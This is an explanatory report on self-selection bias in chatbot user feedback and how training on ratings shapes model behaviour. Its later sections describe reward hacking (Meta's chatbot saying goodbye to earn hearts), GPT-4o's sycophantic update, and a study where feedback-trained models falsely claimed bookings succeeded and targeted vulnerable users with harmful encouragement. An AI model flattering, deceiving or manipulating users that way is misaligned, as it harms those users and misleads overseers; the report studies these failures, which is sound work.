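Training on the WildFeedback data improved models. It raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. However, training on a comparison dataset, in which GPT-4 wrote and judged the responses without user feedback, raised Phi 3's score to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without it. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher on the same test after training on the comparison dataset than after training on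 WildFeedback.

Shi and colleagues also built their own test from users' wishes. They wanted to measure the majority view, so they chose the wishes that most resembled other people's. A user with unusual wishes could contribute a training example, but the test would be unlikely to show whether the trained model served that user any better.

### When ordinary replies help training

Using the content of a complaint seems better than recording only that someone complained. To test this, Liu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite responses from chat logs and trained smaller models on the rewrites. They compared three sets of 20,000 conversations. In the first, the conversations were chosen at random and GPT-4o-mini answered from scratch. In the second, the conversations contained complaints, but it still answered from scratch. In the third, the conversations also contained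 complaints, and it saw the complaint before rewriting the response.

The table shows results for Vicuna-7B, one of the smaller models, with WildChat data. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench, short questions | WildBench, complex requests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random conversations, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
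| Conversations with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Conversations with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint produced the best score on short questions but the worst on complex requests, where the model scored lower than it did with no additional training. Across the four combinations of two models and two conversation sources, the training set that used the complaint ranked first of the three on short questions in three cases and last on complex requests in all four.

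One possible explanation is that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated at first. A model trained to infer unstated wishes may do well when a request is vague but add unwanted changes when the instructions are already complete. Liu and colleagues suggest this hypothesis but didn't test it separately.

Some complaints are also useful only to the person who made them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the correction shouldn't make pasta recipes vegan for everyone else. In the cover-letter example, the wish for a shorter letter may be personal, while the objection to an invented job should apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model sort complaints from real conversations this way, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with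 86.1% of them.

Praise can also mislead a model. In logs from Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found that the requests before positive feedback were of lower quality than random ones. Many came from users who were trying to make the chatbot break its safety rules and praised it for helping them. In WildChat, where people mostly brought everyday tasks, the requests before positive feedback had the highest average quality. Training on praise can therefore help or harm a model, depending on who uses the website.

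Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated user feedback because AI judges fail to recognise the improvements it produces. The earlier study relied on such judges. On the Arena data, its automatic judge preferred the rewrite that used the complaint over the one written from scratch only 19% of the time, and 48% when the judge could also see the complaint.

In their own experiment with real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of problems when given the complaint, up from 70% without it. In cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that version just 34% of the time. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 often failed to favour the responses that matched users' wishes until it received a list of those wishes.

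This is a reasonable criticism of comparisons between two responses, but it may not explain the poor results after training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. For real conversations, human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic decisions about which problems had been fixed (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is stronger for the planted errors, where agreement was 0.81. When Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix a planted error, the judge chose the corrected response 54.6% of the time.

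A specific complaint clearly helps a model fix the response it is about, but it is less certain that training on many such complaints improves a model's answers to other people.

### Whose replies end up in the data

Learning from ordinary replies removes the need to notice and press a button, but people still have to write something after the chatbot responds. A person who asks one question and leaves provides no feedback, just like someone who never used the chatbot. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out the same problem with other behaviour, since a satisfied user may choose not to copy a response. Silence is therefore weak evidence of approval or disapproval.

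The method also gives more influence to people who use chatbots often and complain readily. Suppose one person has 40 conversations a month and complains in 10% of them, while another has two and complains in 5%. On average, the frequent user makes four complaints a month and the occasional user makes one every ten months, a fortyfold difference. Even if both complained in the same share of their conversations, the frequent user would make 20 times as many complaints.

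Replies and ratings may also lean in opposite directions. In WildChat, messages expressing dissatisfaction outnumbered satisfied ones by more than three to one, while about 80% of the rated samples from Claude were positive. The products and counting methods differ, but the contrast is plausible because satisfied users can just leave, without the practical reason to reply that people have when they want a better answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably overrepresents dissatisfied users.

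In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and found that feedback from more users produced stronger models. This suggests that a company has a practical reason to seek feedback from more people instead of collecting more replies from the same ones. But additional users of the same chatbot could still resemble the existing ones. WildChat records users' approximate location and browser details but not their age, education or experience with AI, so researchers can't tell from its logs which kinds of people complain and which leave without complaining.

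## What ratings from a self-selected group can and cannot show

A company could estimate how often its chatbot satisfies users by calculating the approval rate, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. This estimate is accurate only if users are equally likely to rate good and bad responses. A low response rate alone doesn't make it inaccurate, since a thousand ratings of randomly chosen responses would give a good estimate even if they covered only 0.1% of all responses. But users choose what to rate, and they may rate bad responses more often than good ones.

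### How unequal rating rates distort approval

Let Q be the share of responses that satisfy the user. Let a be the share of satisfactory responses that users rate, and b the share of unsatisfactory responses that they rate. If everyone rates honestly, the expected approval rate is

approval = Qa / (Qa + (1 − Q)b)

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses, of which 80% are satisfactory, and users rate 1% of the satisfactory responses and 5% of the others. The 8,000 satisfactory responses produce 80 thumbs-up and the 2,000 unsatisfactory ones produce 100 thumbs-down. Approval is 80 out of 180, or 44%, even though 80% of the responses were satisfactory. With ten times as many responses, there would be 1,800 ratings and approval would still be 44%.

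The size of the distortion depends only on how much more likely users are to rate an unsatisfactory response than a satisfactory one. For example, if satisfactory responses outnumber unsatisfactory ones by four to one, but users are five times as likely to rate an unsatisfactory one, there will be four thumbs-up for every five thumbs-down.

A company that knew both rating rates could correct this distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Dividing the 80 thumbs-up by 1% gives 8,000 responses, and dividing the 100 thumbs-down by 5% gives 2,000, so the estimate is again 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. This is a simple case of reweighting, in which each thumbs-up stands for 100 responses and each thumbs-down for 20.

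Usually, though, the company knows only how many responses its model gave and how many ratings of each kind it received. Every row of this table would produce the same 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down from 10,000 responses.

| Satisfactory responses (Q) | Rating rate when satisfied (a) | Rating rate when dissatisfied (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% |
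| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.89% | 10% |

Xu and colleagues report that users of BlenderBot 3, a deployed chatbot, gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so 54% of the ratings were positive. Crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the unrated messages good. If users were satisfied that often too, they were roughly four times as likely to rate an unsatisfactory message as a satisfactory one. But the crowdworkers were reading other people's conversations and may have been easier to please, in which case the true ratio was lower.

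### Comparing versions and tracking trends

Approval can still show which of two chatbots is better, as long as a and b are the same for both. If the company in the example raises its chatbot's share of satisfactory responses from 80% to 85%, approval rises from 44% to 53%. The increase in approval correctly indicates an improvement, but overstates it as nine percentage points instead of five.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot by their ratings fails if the new version also changes how readily people rate. A chatbot that thanks the user after every response might get more thumbs-up from people who were already satisfied. Approval would then rise without any increase in the share of satisfied users. Randomly assigning users to the two versions makes the groups similar, but it can't prevent this, because the difference in who rates arises after the assignment.

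Trends over time need the same caution. *Who's in Charge?* reports that between 73% and 76% of ratings of Claude were positive in late 2024. It treats trends in the ratings as informative but doesn't treat their level as representative of all conversations. The positive share for the whole dataset was 79.8%, so it must have been higher in other months. A rise from 75% to 80% could mean that responses improved, but it would also happen if satisfied users became a third more likely to rate and nothing else changed.

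Ratings are more dependable for finding faults than for counting them. If a hundred lawyers press thumbs-down and comment that a chatbot invented a court case, the company has good reason to investigate, whatever other users think. But it can't tell from those complaints how many invented cases went unreported.

### When satisfied people rate more often

In the worked example, approval is too low because dissatisfied users rate more. On the auction site eBay, the opposite bias made approval too high. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) analysed 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after each auction. About 99% of the ratings were positive, even though online auctions were a leading source of consumer fraud complaints in the United States.

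Dellarocas and Wood estimated that 81.5% of buyers were satisfied, 17.4% mildly dissatisfied and 1.1% very dissatisfied. Satisfied buyers left a rating 82% of the time, mildly dissatisfied buyers 1.7% of the time and very dissatisfied buyers 41% of the time. Out of 1,000 sales, this gives about 672 positive ratings, three neutral ones and four or five negative ones, so 99% of ratings are positive although almost a fifth of buyers were dissatisfied. Dissatisfied buyers probably stayed silent partly because they feared the seller would retaliate with a bad rating.

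Dellarocas and Wood could estimate how often traders leave ratings because each sale had two possible raters. Suppose that, among sales that satisfied both the buyer and the seller, both rated 40 sales, only the buyer rated another 40 and only the seller rated ten. If the two decide independently, sellers rate about 50% of these sales, because they rated 40 of the 80 that buyers rated. Buyers rate about 80%, because they rated 40 of the 50 that sellers rated. About 10% of the sales (0.2 × 0.5) would then get no rating from either side. The 90 rated sales are the other 90%, so about ten satisfactory sales went unrated. Dellarocas and Wood's model extends this reasoning to every combination of satisfied and dissatisfied traders.

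Traders often respond to each other's ratings, so a second model used the timing of ratings to account for retaliation and returned favours. It estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, close to the first estimate. Both models assume that nobody leaves a positive rating after a bad experience. If some buyers did so out of politeness or fear, fewer were satisfied than the models estimate.

The eBay study's method doesn't transfer to chatbots, because a chatbot doesn't rate its users. But the study shows that a company can't assume dissatisfied people are always more likely to give feedback, so Claude's mostly positive ratings could overstate or understate how often its users are satisfied.

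### Who buys and who reviews

Product reviews have a further source of bias, because people usually decide whether to buy a product before they decide whether to review it. In *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) describe a bias from each decision. Purchasing bias raises the average rating, because people who expect to dislike a product rarely buy it. Under-reporting bias makes moderate opinions less common in reviews, because people with strong feelings are more willing to spend time writing one.

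Together these effects produce a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Columbia Business School describes newer research that also found many extreme ratings, most of them positive, across hundreds of millions of reviews.

To find out what people think when everyone gives an opinion, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon; 60 of them did.

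| | Students | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 stars | 3.54 stars |
| Five stars | 3% | Almost half |
| One star | 7% | 17% |
| Two, three or four stars | Over 90% | Under 40% |

The students also said how strongly they felt about their rating and how willing they would be to post it on Amazon. The two answers had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, which supports the idea that strong feelings lead people to post reviews.

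But the experiment removed both biases at once, since the students hadn't chosen to buy the CD and nearly all of them rated it. It therefore can't show how much of the 0.42-star gap came from who bought the CD and how much from who reviewed it. Separating the two would take a third group of people who had bought the CD themselves and all rated it, which Hu and colleagues suggest for future research. Their experiment also used only one CD, and students may have different tastes from Amazon's customers.

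An average rating can be accurate even when some buyers don't post reviews. If five buyers would give one, two, three, four and five stars, and only the two with extreme opinions post reviews, the average is still three. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that this happens when pleased and displeased buyers are equally likely to post and everyone has bought the product. Even then, the average doesn't show how many people have moderate opinions, and it becomes inaccurate if one group is more likely to post.

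Shoppers seem to know about the self-selection biases in reviews. In *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) found that shoppers look beyond the average to other features of the ratings, but can't fully correct for the people who left no rating.

Chatbots have close equivalents of both biases. People who expect a chatbot to be useless seldom try it, and those who try it and dislike it often leave. If 100 people try a chatbot and the 40 who dislike it stop using it, a survey a month later could show complete satisfaction even if all 60 remaining users answered. Under-reporting is harder to notice in thumbs ratings than in star ratings, because a two-point scale has no middle ratings whose absence would be visible. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products warns that users with moderate views may not leave feedback, and recommends adding other sources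 of data when a team finds this bias.

### People with no chance of rating

The formula for approval leaves out people who never use the chatbot. Reweighting multiplies each rating by one divided by the probability that the response would be rated, so a rating that had a 1% chance of being given counts 100 times. People who don't use the chatbot have no chance of rating it, so they supply no ratings to reweight, and their weight would be undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

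A company could give more weight to ratings from users who resemble non-users. If few people over 65 use its chatbot, it could count each older user's ratings several times. This would correct for age only if older users and older non-users would judge the chatbot alike, which is doubtful when many non-users stay away because they distrust its answers or worry about their data. The company can't use the ratings to test this assumption, because none of them come from non-users.

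Without such an assumption, the company can still calculate how wrong it might be. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a town use a chatbot and 48 of them are satisfied. If none of the other 40 would be satisfied, the share for the town is 48%. If all of them would be, it is 88%. More ratings from the 60 users would not narrow this range.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the target population. If the company only wants to know how satisfied its users are, the answer is 80%. But if it wants to know whether the town would welcome the chatbot at its public library, leaving out the other 40 people is coverage error.

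The company also has to decide whether it is measuring responses or people. Suppose one person receives 90 responses and likes 90% of them, while ten others receive one response each and half of them like it. Overall, 86% of responses are liked, but the average person likes only 54% of the responses they receive. If everyone rated everything, both figures would be correct. Approval rates normally describe responses, so they give the most weight to the heaviest users.

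### Reweighting by topic

Companies know the topic of every conversation, including unrated ones, so they can at least correct for topics that users rate more often than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 9,000 responses about recipes, of which 90% are satisfactory, and 1,000 about taxes, of which 50% are. Users rate 1% of the recipe responses and 10% of the tax responses, whether or not they are satisfied. The company receives 131 thumbs-up among 190 ratings, an approval rate of 69%.

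The true share of satisfactory responses is 86%. Approval is lower because more than half the ratings are for responses about taxes, which make up only a tenth of all responses. If the company calculates approval for each topic and weights it by the topic's share of all responses, it gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. Survey researchers call this post-stratification.

The correction works here because satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often within each topic. If users who get bad tax advice rate more often than users who get good tax advice, the measured approval rate for tax is too low, and weighting the topic correctly doesn't fix that.

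Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to correct for both problems. Their system, which they developed at the technology company Cisco, works as follows:

1. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar prompts into topics.
2. A statistical model estimates how often responses in each topic receive a rating.
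3. A second stage of the model estimates what share of responses in each topic is satisfactory. When a topic has few ratings, the model moves its estimate towards the average for all topics.
4. The system weights the topics by their share of all responses and reports an overall estimate with a range of uncertainty.

The third step of the basic version assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The more elaborate versions estimate separately how likely each group is to rate.

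### A test with simulated raters

To test the system, Morandi and Viswanathan needed to know the quality of every response, so they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 responses to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which made the true share of satisfactory responses 62.5%. The program found 18 topics, and the researchers left out the roughly 49% of responses that didn't fit any of them.

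They then simulated the raters. For each topic, they randomly chose a rate between 2% and 12% at which satisfied users gave ratings, and a factor by which dissatisfied users rated more often. The table shows how many percentage points each of four estimates was from the true share as the maximum factor increased.

| Largest factor allowed | Approval without correction | Weighting by topic only | Separate rating rates, weak assumptions | Separate rating rates, prior knowledge |
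|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The version with prior knowledge had an error of 4 to 13 points throughout. The paper's abstract gives the uncorrected error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points.

Prior knowledge here means the rough assumptions that users typically rate about 7% of satisfactory responses and rate unsatisfactory ones about two and a half times as often. The model's estimates can differ from both. The prior knowledge includes no specific assumption about how good the chatbot is.

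The versions without this knowledge fail because many different values of Q, a and b fit the same ratings, just as many rows of the earlier table fit the 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. For each topic, the model has to find these three unknowns from two numbers, the count of thumbs-up and the count of thumbs-down. More ratings would make those two numbers more precise but would not add a third.

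When the largest factor was 10, the four versions with weak assumptions missed the true share by 22 to 33 percentage points. The basic version estimated 36%, because it treated satisfied and dissatisfied users as equally likely to rate. Another allowed the two groups to rate at different rates but used the same pair of rates for every topic, and it overestimated the share at 85%. A third let the rates vary by topic and estimated 30%, with a range from 14% to 53%.

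The successful version estimated 55%, with a range from 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated this test with 50 new sets of simulated raters, and the range contained the true share every time. But the range was typically about 40 points wide, so a company could use it to tell a very bad chatbot from a very good one, but not to detect an ordinary improvement.

### How far the correction can be trusted

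The simulation closely matched the model's assumptions. Its rating rates were chosen evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, the typical rate the model assumed. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there, and its error rose from 2.5 points to 12.5. On eBay, a correction that assumed dissatisfied people rate two and a half times as often would have raised the 99% figure to 99.6%, even further from the estimated 79%.

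Companies would therefore have to find suitable assumptions for their own products. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving them from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down by assuming that about half of all responses are satisfactory. In the first example, thumbs-up on 0.8% of responses and thumbs-down on 1% would give rating rates of 1.6% for satisfactory responses and 2% for unsatisfactory ones. Dividing the counts by those rates gives 5,000 satisfactory and 5,000 unsatisfactory responses. This shortcut would give 50% satisfactory for any chatbot, however good, because it starts from that assumption.

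Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their model uses the rates only as rough guides, allowing for any true share between 30% and 70%, a range they consider more than wide enough for commercial products. Yet their main example of the problem is a deployed system with 34% approval, for which the corrected estimate is 83%, well outside that range. They take these figures from an earlier filing, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. The 83% appears to come from a correction rather than a direct measurement, so it is weak evidence that the true share was that high.

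The simulated raters were also simpler than real ones. They always rated honestly, and they rated about 17% of responses in the main test, far more than users of most real products do. The test treated GPT-4's judgments as the true quality, and GPT-4 tends to favour long responses and ones that resemble its own. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this, but argue that the test only has to show whether their method can recover a known answer, not whether GPT-4 agrees with people.

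For a real product, they recommend checking the estimate against a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged. If the company chose those conversations at random, the judgments would supply the missing third fact. The company would still have to decide whose judgment to use, because outside judges may disagree with the user, as BlenderBot 3's crowdworkers did on about half of all thumbs-downs.

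## What models learn when they are trained on user ratings

Biases in ratings can affect a chatbot's behavior as well as a company's measurements of its performance. BlenderBot 3 improved after Meta retrained it partly on user ratings, but Meta and OpenAI later found that such training can have unwelcome side effects.

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a café. The chatbot could praise the plan or point out that the rent would take most of her income. Praise might get more thumbs-up because of rater composition (who rates), if people who enjoy encouragement rate often and people who want frank advice rarely do. But praise might get more thumbs-up even if every user rated, because it is pleasant immediately and the rent isn't due for months. That would be an effect of short-term approval (what users reward when they rate quickly).

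The two problems need different remedies. Recruiting more varied raters could make the group more representative, but it wouldn't help if nearly everyone likes praise at first. Asking the same people again six months later could reveal their regrets, though people who don't rate would still be left out.

A company could test whether the self-selection of raters explains a model's flattery by training one model on volunteered ratings and another on ratings from a random sample of users, with everything else the same. If both models flattered people equally, self-selection would not explain the flattery. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published such a comparison.

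### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a response and choose a heart. Han and colleagues found that these hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely related to whether new users stayed. Users who gave hearts to a share of first-day responses ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. As with the research tool Asta, however, the reactions probably didn't cause users to return, so a chatbot that attracts more hearts won't necessarily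 keep more users.

The training worked as follows:

1. The team collected a million responses, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and labelled them by whether they had received a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team added enough of them to make up 10% of the examples.
2. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart.
3. They used it alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from annotators' judgments. Each reward model had its own set of prompts.
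4. The chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model.

In the first step, every response without a heart counted as a negative example, so a satisfied user who didn't know about the long press looked the same as a bored one.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts during live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and the team considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

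They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts received. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. They randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
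| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since about 0.1% of responses normally get a heart, a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million responses. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may leave many hearts.

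The moderate version was modestly less helpful than the baseline, and the aggressive version lost more. Han and colleagues describe the losses as 4% and 16%, percentages that mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 points between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time.

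The loss in safety may have occurred because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, even when it is right to refuse. As a result, the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward model instead.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length barely changed. Both versions trained on hearts ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

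In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People had put hearts on goodbyes because a pleasant conversation was ending, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye regardless of whether the conversation was ending. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

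The mix of users who gave ratings is not a good explanation for the chatbot's goodbyes. Training on ratings from a representative group would have produced the same behavior if that group also tended to put hearts on goodbyes.

The cheerfulness is harder to explain. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which are similar to the uses where hearts were already common. If people who wanted companionship left most of the hearts, their taste in tone may have influenced how the chatbot answered questions about a mortgage. But Han and colleagues don't report who left the hearts, or whether the additional ones came from new people or from people who were already leaving them. Every chatbot in the live test had learned either from the same pool of reactions or from none.

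A side experiment makes one technical explanation less likely, namely that hearts might teach a reward model less than direct comparisons do because they label single responses from separate conversations. The team took a public dataset of comparisons, randomly dropped one response from each pair, and labelled the remaining responses good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences, so the format of the feedback made little difference. However, the experiment left out self-selection, because the team dropped responses at random, whereas real users choose what to react to.

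### Meta's later use of ratings

Another Meta team became more cautious about training on reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe models for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict thumbs, hearts, written comments and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards, for four reasons:

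- Users often ignore a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
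- The predictor relies too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Most of these reasons concern when people react and what they react to. The third could also concern who reacts, because the people who want romantic role-play may differ from those who want images.

Annotators' preferences supply the main reward, and the team now uses predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies only as extra scores when selecting training examples. Users who never rate still have some influence, because the team tests new versions on live traffic and measures how many people use them and how much they use them. Its best versions raised these two measures by 8.8% and 19.4%.

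One version, V12, showed how a reward model can mislead a developer. A reward model trained on user conversations favoured V12's responses over its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations favoured them only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people using the chatbot hardly changed, and usage per person fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues cite this failure as a further reason for caution with user signals. But their main reward came from annotators, so the failure is better evidence that training too hard on any imperfect reward model can backfire.

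They also found that style can change without any reward for it. They removed all emojis from responses before scoring, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations. Some of the cheerfulness in the heart experiment could have a similar cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24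 hours.

OpenAI's update added the thumbs signal to training and also aimed to make better use of more recent data and of memory, the information ChatGPT has stored about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the thumbs signal had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

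A made-up example shows how adding a second signal can change which response training favours. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank response 7 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank response gets 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 points and the flattering one gets 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6. Training now favours the flattering response, even though the primary signal still ranks the two correctly.

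OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before the update. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the March version OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good but included none for sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The Decoder gives a harsher account, in which the version won its live tests because users came back more often, and management approved it even though the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was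 too sycophantic.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used such ratings in the live test as one measure of whether users liked the result. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published soon after the rollback, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The Decoder's report gives this explanation some support, since a company can count return visits from everyone in a test, including people who never press a rating button. If users in general came back more often, the version's appeal wasn't limited to people who habitually rate responses.

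But the mix of users who gave ratings can't be ruled out as a contributing factor, because OpenAI published nothing about whose ratings were used in training. The people who complained publicly may have been different from those who had pressed thumbs-up, or the same people may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it. OpenAI could check this by comparing individual users' ratings over time.

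After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain there what had changed.

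OpenAI also planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback. These users might notice a strange change in tone sooner than a random user would, and they could explain it in words. But they would be volunteers too, and probably more enthusiastic about ChatGPT than most, so a test meant to reduce the reliance on short-term approval could make the raters less representative.

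### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to harm real people in order to see whether their ratings encourage it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following loop:

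1. The model talked to simulated users, which were themselves played by language models.
2. The simulated users rated its responses.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, and the new model began the next round.

They built four settings in which a harmful or dishonest response could please the user.

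| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
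| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. This is realistic for the booking setting, where no user can see the failed tool, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only some of the users rewarding harmful encouragement. Even when such users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

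Even such a small group can affect what a model learns. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and a warning −1, and all other users do the opposite. A model that warns everyone gets an average rating of 0.96, and one that encourages everyone gets −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 1 by encouraging the vulnerable users and warning the rest. The majority's ratings therefore keep the model from encouraging everyone, but they don't protect the vulnerable users.

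The model needs some clue to tell vulnerable users from others. In the main experiment, vulnerable users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and the others had backgrounds suggesting independence. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on telling the model that users were gullible. A real chatbot could find clues in the conversation or in its memory of the user. It usually has no information about a paid annotator, so annotators are harder to target individually.

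This is the only one of the three cases in which researchers varied the mix of raters, and the result casts doubt on the idea that a representative sample would solve the problem. If 2% of the population is vulnerable, 2% of a perfectly representative sample will be too. Training on that sample's ratings will still reward a model for targeting vulnerable users, because they approve of responses that harm them and the model can recognise who they are.

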